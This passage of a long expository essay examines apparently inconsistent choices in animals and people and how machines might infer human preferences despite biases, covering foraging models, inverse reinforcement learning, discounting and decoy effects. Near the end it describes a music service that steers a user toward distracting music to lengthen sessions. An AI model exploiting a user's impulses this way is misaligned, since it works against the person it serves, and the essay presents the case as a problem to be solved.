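In the first row, for instance, starting at the safe site gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and starting at the middling site gives 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.6 = 0.816. The animal should choose middling over safe, rich over middling, and safe over rich. It is equally hungry on the first morning in every case, so a change in hunger does not explain the cycle. The animal should choose safe over rich because, if it comes home from the safe site with nothing, it can still go to the rich site later.

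The example also breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the chance that the animal picks one of the others. The animal should never start at the safe site when only the safe and middling sites are available, but it should always start at the safe site when the rich site is available too. Trimmer showed in 2013 that optimal behavior can violate regularity. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, explains his result by the same insurance effect.

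Not every claim of this kind holds up. Waksberg and colleagues argued that irregular choice could outcompete rational choice even when an animal's current options carry no information about its future ones. Fawcett and colleagues, including McNamara, Houston and Trimmer, object that no rule in that model could take the animal's energy reserves into account, so the best possible rule was not among the rules compared.

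### Hungry starlings, confused worms and consistent flies

Biologists have found many animals that seem to choose inconsistently. When wild rufous hummingbirds choose between two flowers, they prefer the one whose nectar varies less, but when they choose among three, they prefer the one with intermediate variation. Some of these findings have a simpler explanation than the foraging models.

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that researchers can explain a choice to a person but have to train an animal by letting it try the options many times. This training may leave some animals better fed than others. Nobody thinks a diner irrational for preferring lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later.

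Researchers tested this idea on starlings. One option gave the birds more food after a longer wait, and another gave less food after a shorter wait. Both gave 0.5 units of food per second of waiting. A third option, the decoy, gave only 0.25 units per second. There were two decoys, used in separate treatments, and one brought in more food over a session than the other. If starlings judge an option by comparing it with the others available, swapping the decoys should change their preference between the two main options.

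Six birds tended to prefer the larger, slower meal more strongly with the leaner decoy (*p* = 0.06). They also seemed to break regularity, because they chose the smaller, quicker meal a larger share of the time when the richer decoy was on offer than in two-option trials during the leaner treatment. But the birds were also hungrier in the leaner treatment. The researchers gave another six birds extra food to even out the difference in hunger, and found no effect of the decoys (*p* = 0.68).

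With only six birds, that second result is weak evidence that the decoys had no effect at all. A further experiment, which used no decoys, strengthens the case. The researchers gave birds different amounts of extra food to match what each decoy would have supplied, and this alone changed the birds' preference in the same direction.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger also explains an earlier finding about gray jays. One group of jays had chosen 25 times between one raisin and three, and another group had chosen 25 times between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 cm inside a tube and three raisins 70 cm inside, where the jays presumably felt less safe. The second group was more willing to go further in for three raisins. Before the tube test, jays in the first group had collected about 62 raisins each and those in the second only 25, so the second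 group had more to gain from the larger reward. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals' choices.

Inconsistency may also be more common when it does the animal little harm. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, a well-fed monkey named Ada made several cyclic choices among foods, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Hunger made the monkeys more consistent.

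Hunger doesn't explain the behavior of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish and counted how many crawled to each of the odors or salts at its edges. The worms needed no training because they are born attracted to these substances. The researchers tested 28 options in all 378 possible pairs. In more than 85% of pairs, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own.

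Three odors produced a clear exception. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a cycle even if each member has a consistent ranking, as can happen in majority voting. To check for this, the researchers retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now went to diacetyl, so they had no stable preference for trimethylthiazole.

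When the dish held isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and a plain buffer solution, about twice as many worms chose isoamyl alcohol as chose diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, the ratio reversed, although only about 10% of the worms went to trimethylthiazole. Such cases are rare, and of the 243 sets of three different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence, 3% formed a full cycle.

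Iwanir and colleagues traced the effect to single sensory neurons. One pair responds to both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the air, trimethylthiazole repelled the worms instead of attracting them, but trimethylthiazole did not reduce their attraction to diacetyl. Mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor approached trimethylthiazole whether or not diacetyl was present. The two signals seem to interfere with each other because they share neurons. Knowing this mechanism does not rule out that the worms benefit from it, since neurons would have to carry out an adaptive rule too. The concentrations may not have been typical of the worms' natural surroundings, and the experiment did not measure whether inconsistent worms found less food.

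Some animals choose very consistently. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) let male flies choose among females from several genetically uniform lines. The males' choices ranked the lines in a single order, and their choosiness helped them father as many offspring as possible. There were ten lines, according to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, which makes 45 possible pairings. If coin tosses had decided those pairings, they would have produced a single order about once in ten million tries.

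Transitive choices between pairs are not enough to show that an animal maximises a utility function, because they do not show whether it prefers more of a good thing to less. The study of bacterial foods also varied the amounts, and found that worms chose as if they were maximising utility. The same species therefore chooses consistently among these foods but not among some mixtures of odors.

### Good rules in unfamiliar places

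In the foraging models, an animal that breaks the axioms gets more food or lives longer than one that obeys them. Any fixed ranking of A, B and C would lose the forager at least 2 units of energy on one of the pairs. Other violations are by-products or mismatches. For instance, a quick rule that usually works may spread even if it sometimes gives inconsistent answers, because a more accurate one would take too much time or energy.

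A choice that is optimal in the wild can be a mistake in a laboratory. Suppose an experimenter offers the forager A and C, and hides B until the animal has chosen. In the wild, if B is absent now, it will be absent later, so the animal takes A and gets 20. In the laboratory, C followed by two helpings of B would have yielded 34. Fawcett and colleagues think many experiments have this flaw, because the options in one trial do not predict those in the next, but the animal may behave as if they do. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the behavioral ecologist Tanya Latty, who has found inconsistent choices in slime molds, adds that animals in nature rarely see all their options at once and mostly decide whether to eat one item or keep looking.

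Explanations of this sort are easy to invent. Huneman and Martens warn that a biologist can defend almost any odd choice as a side effect of a rule that does well in more common situations, as long as nobody measures how common those situations were. Experiments that change the conditions would give better evidence. Latty suggests training animals on foods that disappear and reappear with different probabilities, which should change their choices if the foraging model is right. Fawcett and colleagues expect stronger biases in species that live on short-lived, clumped food, such as fruit and nectar, than in grazing animals. As of 2025, *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* listed the effect of such biases on fitness in the wild as a question for future studies.

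The models prove that natural selection can favor incoherent choices, but it is less certain that they explain the behavior of any particular animal. The starlings' choices were probably due to hunger, and the worms' may be due to a quirk of their neural wiring.

### Describing the options more finely

Many economists would deny that the forager was incoherent. Herbert Gintis told Nature News that there was "nothing anomalous or even surprising" in the result, because the animal really has more than three options.

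Huneman and Martens develop this reply with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you accept. The acquaintance then also offers you cocaine, and you decide to stay at home. The extra option reversed your choice between tea and staying at home, but only because you learned something about your host from it. Tea with a respectable acquaintance and tea with a cocaine user are different outcomes, even though you would choose either by saying yes to tea.

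The forager's choice of C also leads to different outcomes on different menus. If we describe each choice by everything the animal eats over the 20 units of time, there are four outcomes: C followed by two helpings of B (34), four helpings of B (32), A (20), and C followed by nothing (18). Their order is transitive, and the animal always picks the highest one available. Veit similarly argues that a strategy for the whole winter can be the best available even if the single choices within it form a cycle.

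This reply shows that the forager does have a utility function, energy over time, which an observer could infer from its choices by taking the future into account. It also shows how the forager can avoid the money pump. A trader could take B away, charge the animal for swapping C for A, bring B back and start again, but the animal would pay only if it wrongly believed that B was gone for good.

The rescue does not extend to the creatures discussed earlier that do better when their luck is independent than when they share it. A utility function over a creature's own offspring cannot capture this advantage. Outcomes such as "three offspring while everyone else had one" would capture it, but Huneman and Martens, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, argue that an animal is unlikely to know how the rest of its population is doing. They conclude that such animals don't maximise fitness, so there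 is no reason to expect coherence from them.

A finer description of the outcomes also weakens the axioms, because more patterns of choice satisfy them. Three foods make four menus, the three pairs and the full set, and an animal can pick one food from each menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. If the outcomes are simply A, B and C, only 6 of these patterns fit a ranking without ties. With Huneman and Martens' four outcomes, 10 patterns fit. If each food counts as a different outcome on every menu, there are nine outcomes and none appears on two menus, so all 24 patterns fit.

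Some philosophers accept that we should keep looking for a description that fits. Donald Davidson compared preference to length. If measurements suggested that one stick was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would question the measurements before giving up the idea that length is transitive. The economist Paul Anand replied with a comparison to sport, where a low-ranked team may have just the right players to beat the champions, and nobody concludes that someone misread the score. Veit reports both arguments and concludes that transitivity is a useful assumption for some purposes and not for others. That is reasonable advice for building a scientific model, but someone who has to act on a person's preferences still wouldn't know which description to use.

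Biologists can check the description of the forager in two ways. They can measure how much energy the animal gets, which gives them a standard that does not depend on its choices. They can also teach it that B will return even when B is out of sight, and see whether it switches from A to C. For a worm, we could just as easily treat "diacetyl with trimethylthiazole nearby" as a separate outcome that worms happen to like more, but the only evidence for this in the experiment is the choice it is meant to explain.

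People are often somewhere between these cases. Huneman and Martens mention shoppers who choose a $150 television over a $200 one, but take the $200 one when there is also a $500 model. Perhaps they infer from the $500 model that good televisions cost more than they thought, in which case switching is sensible. Or perhaps it only makes $200 look cheap, and the shop has manipulated them into spending another $50. Both explanations fit the purchase. One could tell shoppers the full range of models and prices beforehand, and see whether the $500 model still affects their choice when it gives them no new information.

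The same test would not settle the case of the cashews. The guests learned nothing about future food when Thaler took the bowl away, since they knew it was in the pantry. To make their choices coherent, we have to count the discomfort of looking at uneaten nuts as part of the outcome, and we have no measure like the forager's energy total for checking whether it belongs there.

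## First view: biases hide true preferences that can be inferred

The discomfort of looking at uneaten nuts may not count as part of the outcome. On the first view, each guest has coherent preferences and would rather sit down to dinner with an appetite than fill up on cashews, but the sight of the bowl makes them act against those preferences. Reaching for a nut is then a mistake, like misreading a price tag. The pull of visible food may have kept our ancestors alive, but that gives the guests no reason to follow it.

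People reason this way about one another all the time. Someone may smoke every day, wish to quit and regret each cigarette. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that a model could predict this person's smoking very well and still fail to identify what they value. Economists usually judge how well off people are by what they choose, so they had already been looking for a principled way to discount choices like these.

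### Setting aside choices made under bad conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe every choice by the options on offer and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time, the order of the list and which option is the default. These conditions can change what the person does but don't matter to someone judging the result. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

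We can apply this method to the forager that takes B over A, C over B and A over C, and takes C when all three foods are present. It never takes A when B is present, so B ranks above A, and it never takes B when C is present, so C ranks above B. It takes A when only A and C are present but C when all three are, so the method leaves A and C unranked. If we know what would be chosen from every finite menu, the method's rankings can never form a cycle. A menu made up of the options in a cycle would leave nothing to choose, because each option would have another on the menu ranked above it.

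This caution can leave us without an answer. If the guests would turn the nuts down before the party but eat them at the table, neither eating nor abstaining is unambiguously chosen unless we disregard one of the two choices.

Bernheim and Rangel would throw out a choice if the person misunderstood the options, for example because of poor attention, a memory lapse or a wrong forecast. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This does not show that they want to be run over. On this definition, a mistake is a choice made under suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices under better ones. Evidence other than the choices themselves can show that conditions were suspect. If someone picks one option after hearing a description and another after reading part of it in a room we learn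 was dark, we should trust the first choice.

The same economists had earlier applied this idea to addiction. They argued that repeated drug use damages a brain system that forecasts rewards, causing it to malfunction when the addict sees something associated with the drug. Choices made at those moments rest on bad information, so in their view we should infer the addict's preferences from choices made in other circumstances, such as a decision to lock the drug away. Applying this argument to the cashews would require evidence that seeing a nut disrupts a guest's forecasts, since the guests knew what was in the bowl.

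A choice made in advance is not necessarily better. Some people think we judge best when calm, while others think we can appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. Asking the guests which choice should count does not help, because they would also be answering at a distance from the reward. Bernheim and Rangel's procedure for discarding mistakes can be used under the first view, but they do not endorse its psychology. They define welfare by choice alone and avoid any claim about hidden true objectives.

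Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, go further and count a choice as inferior if the person would change it given "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". One of their examples closely resembles the cashew party. A cafeteria could move the desserts to a separate place, so that diners have to get up and fetch one after the meal. According to standard economics, this makes dessert-eaters worse off and helps nobody. But some diners would prefer the new arrangement, because they could resist a dessert across the room but would eat one in front of them.

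The evidence from savings is larger in scale. In one study, enrollment of new employees in a retirement plan rose from 49% to 86% when the employer signed them up automatically and let them opt out. Another plan let employees commit in advance to saving more whenever they got a raise. Those who joined raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of their pay in a little over two years, and very few dropped out.

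Thaler and Sunstein treat a low number of opt-outs as a sign that people are satisfied. This is weak evidence, because they also suggest that defaults stick mainly through inertia, which would keep dissatisfied people enrolled too. Another experiment avoids this problem because employees only had to say which investment portfolio they preferred. Researchers showed them the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios, including the one they had chosen for themselves. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the one that copied their colleagues' median choices.

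On this view, the choices to trust are those people would make with full information and willpower, but people never choose under those conditions. To infer those choices, we have to subtract the effects of ignorance and temptation from their actual choices. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that this would leave any definite preferences.

### Inferring the preference and the bias together

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate preferences from biases by calculation. A machine observes a person's behavior and looks for the reward function (the numbers that stand for what the person wants) that best explains it. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so the result depends heavily on what the machine assumes about the planner, the process that turns the person's wants into acts.

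The usual assumption is that people choose well, apart from random noise. The probability of choosing an option worth *u* is proportional to e^(α*u*), where α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With α = 1, a person picks an option worth 2 over an option worth 1 about 73% of the time. This model allows for random mistakes but not for temptation. If a guest takes cashews from a bowl forty times in an evening, a machine using the model has to conclude that the guest wants them, even if the guest was trying to stop.

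Evans and colleagues add planners with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything *d* steps in the future by

1 / (1 + *kd*)

where *k* sets how impatient the person is. Let *k* be 1 and each step a day, which is far too impatient for most people but keeps the arithmetic short. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. The two are equally attractive when the $100 is nine days away. Any closer than that, and the person abandons the plan. Exponential discounting, which multiplies by the same factor for every day of delay, never produces such a switch.

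A naive hyperbolic planner expects to keep wanting what they want now, while a sophisticated one foresees that their preferences will change and plans around it.

In the main example, a walker can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a donut shop. Alice ignores the nearer branch and takes the shortest route to the café. That route goes past the second branch, where she stops and eats a donut. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second branch.

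The same preferences could produce both walks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 in total and the donut 2. With *k* = 1, the values are as follows.

| Where the walker is | Option | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nearer donut branch | 7 | 0.36 |
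| At the start | Second donut branch | 9 | 0.27 |
| At the start | Café, shortest route | 12 | 0.73 |
| At the start | Café, longer route | 16 | 0.56 |
| At the second branch | Donut | 0 | 6.00 |
| At the second branch | Café | 3 | 2.10 |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the café because it has the highest value at the start, 0.73, and she does not expect to change her mind at the door of the donut shop. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the shortest route would end in a donut, worth 0.27 to her now, so she takes the longer one.

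The machine observes only the walk, so it considers every combination of planner and preferences. By Bayes' rule, a combination's probability after the walk is proportional to its probability before the walk times the chance that it would produce that walk. Suppose four combinations start out equally likely. A noisy planner would take Alice's route 2% of the time if they prefer donuts and 1% if they prefer the café. A planner who prefers the café would take it 15% of the time if they are naive and 2% if they are sophisticated. These add up to 20%, so the naive planner gets a probability of 15/20, or 75%. The three combinations with a preference for the café have a total probability of 90%, although Alice ate a donut. If the machine had considered only noisy planners, it would have calculated that Alice was twice as likely to prefer donuts as the café.

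Evans and colleagues' model supports more precise inferences. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for the café, but not so much more that she could have walked past the donut shop. The model also allows for false beliefs. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing it was closed.

To check whether such inferences are reasonable, the researchers asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 subjects first saw evidence that the walker liked the café, then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other subjects, without that background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and a preference for one particular branch more often than temptation. Those explanations also scored higher in the model.

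A final group of 50 subjects saw three walks by one person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the subjects thought so too. With so few subjects, 54% is hard to tell from an even split, but anyone who only counted meals would have chosen the donut shop. Agreement between the model and the subjects doesn't prove that either is right about the walker, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

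Knowing that a person discounts hyperbolically may not be enough to infer their preferences. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that such a person's behavior generally reveals too little about their reward function to determine the best course of action for them.

### Learning the bias from examples

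A wrong guess about the bias can do damage. For example, a graduate student might start a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline after many late nights. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. But a machine that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) joke that the machine could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

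Their alternative is to learn the planner from data. Any reward function can fit any behavior when paired with the right planner, so they needed assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough, because someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves just like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. So they also assumed either that the machine is given the person's reward function for some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

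The experiment used simulated walkers in place of people. Each walker moved through a maze of 14 by 14 squares, and seven squares in each maze carried a reward or penalty. When some rewards were known, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 mazes to predict a walker's moves from the maze and its rewards. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted their guess about the rewards in another 1,000 mazes until the predicted moves matched the walker's actual moves. To score a guess, they had a perfect planner act on it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner collected.

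| Simulated walker | Network assumes a perfect planner | Network assumes a noisy planner | Network learns the planner, some rewards known | Exact calculation, near-perfect planner assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Noisy and naive hyperbolic | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
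| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked best on average. A version given no information about rewards, but started from a network trained to imitate perfect planners, averaged 86.4%. Without that starting point, the score fell to 2.6%, so the result depended mostly on the assumption that people are roughly good at getting what they want. Yet a machine can predict people well while learning almost nothing about what they want. For the perfect walker, the version that scored 2.6% predicted 72.4% of moves in new mazes, compared with 62.0% for the version given some rewards.

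Shah and colleagues were still disappointed. A neural network only approximates planning, and for a perfect walker it did about 11 percentage points worse than an exact calculation. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases. But the exact calculation did very badly with some noisy walkers, so their results favor learning more than their conclusion suggests.

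The assumption that real people plan the same way across similar tasks is harder to defend. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases for different tasks. The evolutionary model of temptation predicts this too, since its penalty applies to food in sight but not to a hunt.

A later method, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), does not use a planner. It trains a system on examples of behavior paired with known rewards, so that the system learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. The system scored close to the maximum on the maze benchmark, and on simulated robot tasks it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The people it later observes must behave like those in the training examples, but nobody has to describe their biases.

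Somebody has to know the rewards in those examples. Experimenters can set the rewards by asking people to play for points, but they cannot decide how much a guest values having an appetite for dinner. To estimate that from the guest's behavior or statements, they must already have decided which of those to trust.

### When a bias makes people easier to understand

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biases often make people's wants easier to infer for a machine that knows exactly what the biases are. Perfectly rational people who want different things may behave identically, but if they were biased, their behavior might differ in ways that reveal what each of them wants.

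Noise is the simplest example. Suppose one person values tea at 2 and juice at 1, and another values tea at 3 and juice at 1. If both are perfectly rational, they always choose tea, so their choices can't show who likes it more. If both are noisy with α = 1, the first chooses tea 73% of the time and the second 88%, so the machine can tell them apart. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisy choices fully reveal the reward when rational choices would reveal nothing about it.

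The same effect appeared with systematic biases. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into a lane, and the machine had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. The functions differed in how much the driver wanted to go fast. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so the machine learned almost nothing (0.004 on a scale where full knowledge would be about 1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead and cared a lot about speed overtook by going off the road. Drivers like this revealed much more, with a score of 0.696.

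The researchers also tested eight departures from perfect planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, in 20 small random environments. With enough data, seven of the eight made the simulated person's preferences easier to infer than a rational person's for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

The temptation model gives a similar result for cashews. Suppose a host knows that resisting visible nuts lowers a guest's utility by 0.2. A guest who leaves them alone must think that eating them would do at least 0.2 of harm. If the guest felt no temptation, the host could infer only that the guest expected some harm, however small.

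A machine that infers people's preferences from their behavior has to know how strong their biases are. Chan and colleagues found that when a machine treated biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. A roughly correct model helped a good deal. In many cases, a machine that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noise. But to benefit from a bias, the machine needed a precise model of it.

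All of this happened in simulation because, as Chan and colleagues explain, nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. This limits the whole approach. If researchers collected people's behavior along with the rewards they reported, and were wrong about how biases had affected those reports, the test could not reveal the error.

### Distracted drivers and undecided viewers

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the approach to more kinds of bias and more realistic settings, though it is still mostly theoretical or based on simulated people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies drivers who overlook things. A driver from southern California may ignore ice on the road, and a machine that assumes full attention could mistake this for a willingness to take risks. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers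 with different habits of attention and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. They recovered harmless habits, such as ignoring traffic cones, better than dangerous ones, such as ignoring parked cars, because even a driver inclined to overlook a parked car usually notices it when there is a risk of a crash. They also applied the method to real road scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, though with artificial drivers. The machine is told what the driver wants and infers only the bias, which is the easier half of the problem.

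People may also not know yet what they like. Someone new to films might try several genres before settling on thrillers, so a recommendation system should not treat their early choices as settled tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a machine can be guaranteed to learn about such a person's preferences. If the machine assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, it can learn which choice is best by copying the person's last choice. But no method can guarantee learning how much better that choice is than the others. If the person instead ends up choosing noisily in line with their true tastes, the machine can recover the strengths of those tastes, up to a fixed total, from how often the person chooses each option. The noise is useful for the same reason as in the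 tea example.

The machine may be designed to pursue a goal that differs from the user's. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. The user opens a music service to play calm music while working, but the impulsive side listens longer to distracting music, and the service earns more from longer sessions. If distracting music keeps the user listening for 20 songs and calm music for 10, the user has to refuse the distracting music more than half the time to steer the service toward calm music. A machine with the right model of the user could have spared the reflective side this effort.

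Researchers have begun to apply similar corrections to language models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* adjusts the assumed level of human rationality for each answer, to keep good answers to questions that often trigger a bias.

### What to do with the bowl

On this view, a machine serving Thaler's guests should treat them much like Alice. They reach for the nuts but are thankful when the nuts are gone, as we would expect of people who wanted to keep their appetite for dinner and gave in to temptation. The machine should move the bowl to the pantry and tell everyone where it is, so that anyone who wants nuts can fetch some. It should not conclude that the guests dislike nuts, and could still serve nuts when no dinner follows. The thanks may have been mere politeness, so the machine should also ask the next guests before they arrive whether they would like nuts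 on the table.

This advice is less clear for a guest who would have resisted anyway. If the penalty for leaving visible food uneaten is a bias that hides the guest's true preferences, abstaining is really worth just as much with the bowl in view, so the machine has no reason to move the bowl, even though the guest is glad when it's gone. If the machine counts the penalty as part of what the guest wants, it has a reason to move the bowl. But then the guest who gave in made no mistake, because with the nuts on the table, eating them was better than looking at them.

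## Second view: apparent biases are good decisions under limits

On the second view, it is unfair to compare people with someone who has full information and unlimited willpower and treat the difference as error, as the first view does. Considering more options takes time and effort, so someone who stops early may be doing as well as anyone could with the same limits. A value learner should therefore model a person's limits before treating any of their choices as a mistake.

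The magazine essay *We don’t have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (Works in Progress, 2022) compares research on biases to astronomy before Copernicus. Astronomers who believed the planets circled the Earth had to keep adding corrections to their model. The essay treats all of the more than 200 entries in Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases as corrections to a false model of how people decide.

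### Rules that suit an environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer is the best-known defender of ecological rationality, which judges a rule by how well it works in a particular environment. Catching a ball is a standard example. A fielder could try to calculate where the ball will land from its speed, its angle and the wind, but it is much easier to keep moving so that the angle of gaze to the ball stays constant. A fielder who does this may back away and then run in again, or follow a curve. The rule still gets the fielder to the ball, even though the path looks like a bias to anyone who expects a straight line.

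Rules like this are called heuristics. They ignore some of the information, which saves effort and can improve accuracy. Statisticians often simplify a model because a complicated one can fit chance variation in a small sample as if it were a real pattern.

In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe two heuristics that suit different environments. "Take-the-best" decides by the most reliable clue on which the options differ, and "tallying" counts how many clues favour each option. Suppose a diner uses three yes-or-no clues to choose between two restaurants. If the clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, each outweighs all the less reliable ones combined, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up the weights. If the clues deserve equal weight, tallying always gives the right answer, but take-the-best fails when the first clue favours one restaurant and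 the other two favour its rival.

### Expected utility minus the cost of deciding

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, consider all the procedures that a particular brain could carry out. The resource-rational procedure is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

The cost matters because a person cannot spend the same time and attention on anything else.

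Lieder and Griffiths regard resource rationality as a version of ecological rationality, but it takes more information to establish. We can see whether a fielder can catch balls by following a rule without knowing how valuable the fielder's attention is. To show that the rule is resource-rational, we also need to know what other procedures the fielder's brain could use and how much time and mental effort each would take.

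Working out the best procedure for a decision would often take more effort than the decision is worth. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, childhood development and experience have already solved most of this problem, and that people usually just apply a simple rule.

A shopper looking for a good offer shows how the trade-off works. Offers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each look costs 1, and the shopper can go back to an earlier offer. If the best offer so far is *b*, the next one beats it with probability (10 − *b*)/10, and by (10 − *b*)/2 on average when it does. Another look therefore gains

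(10 − *b*)²/20

on average. At *b* = 4 this is 1.8, so another look is worth its cost. At *b* = 6 it is only 0.8, so the shopper should stop. The gain equals the cost at about 5.5.

| Procedure | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first offer | 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Take the first offer above 5.5 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| See five offers and take the best | 5 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
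| See ten offers and take the best | 10 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

The shopper who sees ten offers gets the best one on average, but spends more on looking than it is worth.

Suppose a machine watches a shopper stop at 6 and assumes that looking is free. Anyone who wanted a better offer would then have looked again, so the machine wrongly infers that the shopper does not care about better offers. If it later shops for this person, it may accept an offer of 2. A machine that accounts for the cost of looking can instead infer how much the shopper cares. Someone who keeps looking until they find an 8 will pay 1 for an average gain of 0.2, so each point must be worth about 5 to them.

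The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing is the best strategy for certain problems in which gathering information uses time or other resources, provided the person adjusts what counts as good enough.

Limits on thinking can also make a biased estimate useful. Someone deciding whether to take a risk may have time to imagine only a few of the possible outcomes. If they imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability, they will probably miss a rare disaster. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths showed that it is better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. This may help explain why people judge vivid events to be more common than they are.

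### Why a useless option can carry information

A decoy is an option that nobody should choose but that changes the choice between two others. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) give the example of someone who prefers an apple to a cake with 30 grams of sugar, but switches to that cake after learning that a cake with 40 grams is also available. This switch violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rate-maximising foragers violate it too, but Howes and colleagues' explanation applies even to a single choice with no later choices to consider.

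In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Wedell, people chose between gambles such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. One version of the question added a 78% chance of $10, which is clearly worse than the first gamble. Another added a 62% chance of $13, which is clearly worse than the second. In about 20% of cases, people chose the first gamble in the first version and the second gamble in the second version.

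Howes and colleagues argue that the decoy is informative if people can't judge exactly how good each gamble is. Suppose someone knows nothing about options A, B and D except that no two are equally good. There are six possible rankings, and B beats A in half of them. The person then learns that B beats D, which leaves three:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B beats A in two of the three, so the probability that B is better has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The person should now choose B, even though they have learned nothing new about A.

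People facing Wedell's gambles knew more than this, so the researchers also simulated a chooser that had a noisy estimate of each gamble's value and could tell which gambles had higher probabilities or larger prizes. When it used both kinds of information, it earned more on average than when it used the estimates alone, and it showed reversals like those in the experiment. The reversals disappeared when the estimates contained no noise.

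Several studies found that people make fewer reversals when they are in a hurry. The explanation also fits this result, whereas carelessness would lead to more reversals. In the simulation, reversals become rarer when the chooser makes more errors in comparing probabilities and prizes, as people in a hurry might.

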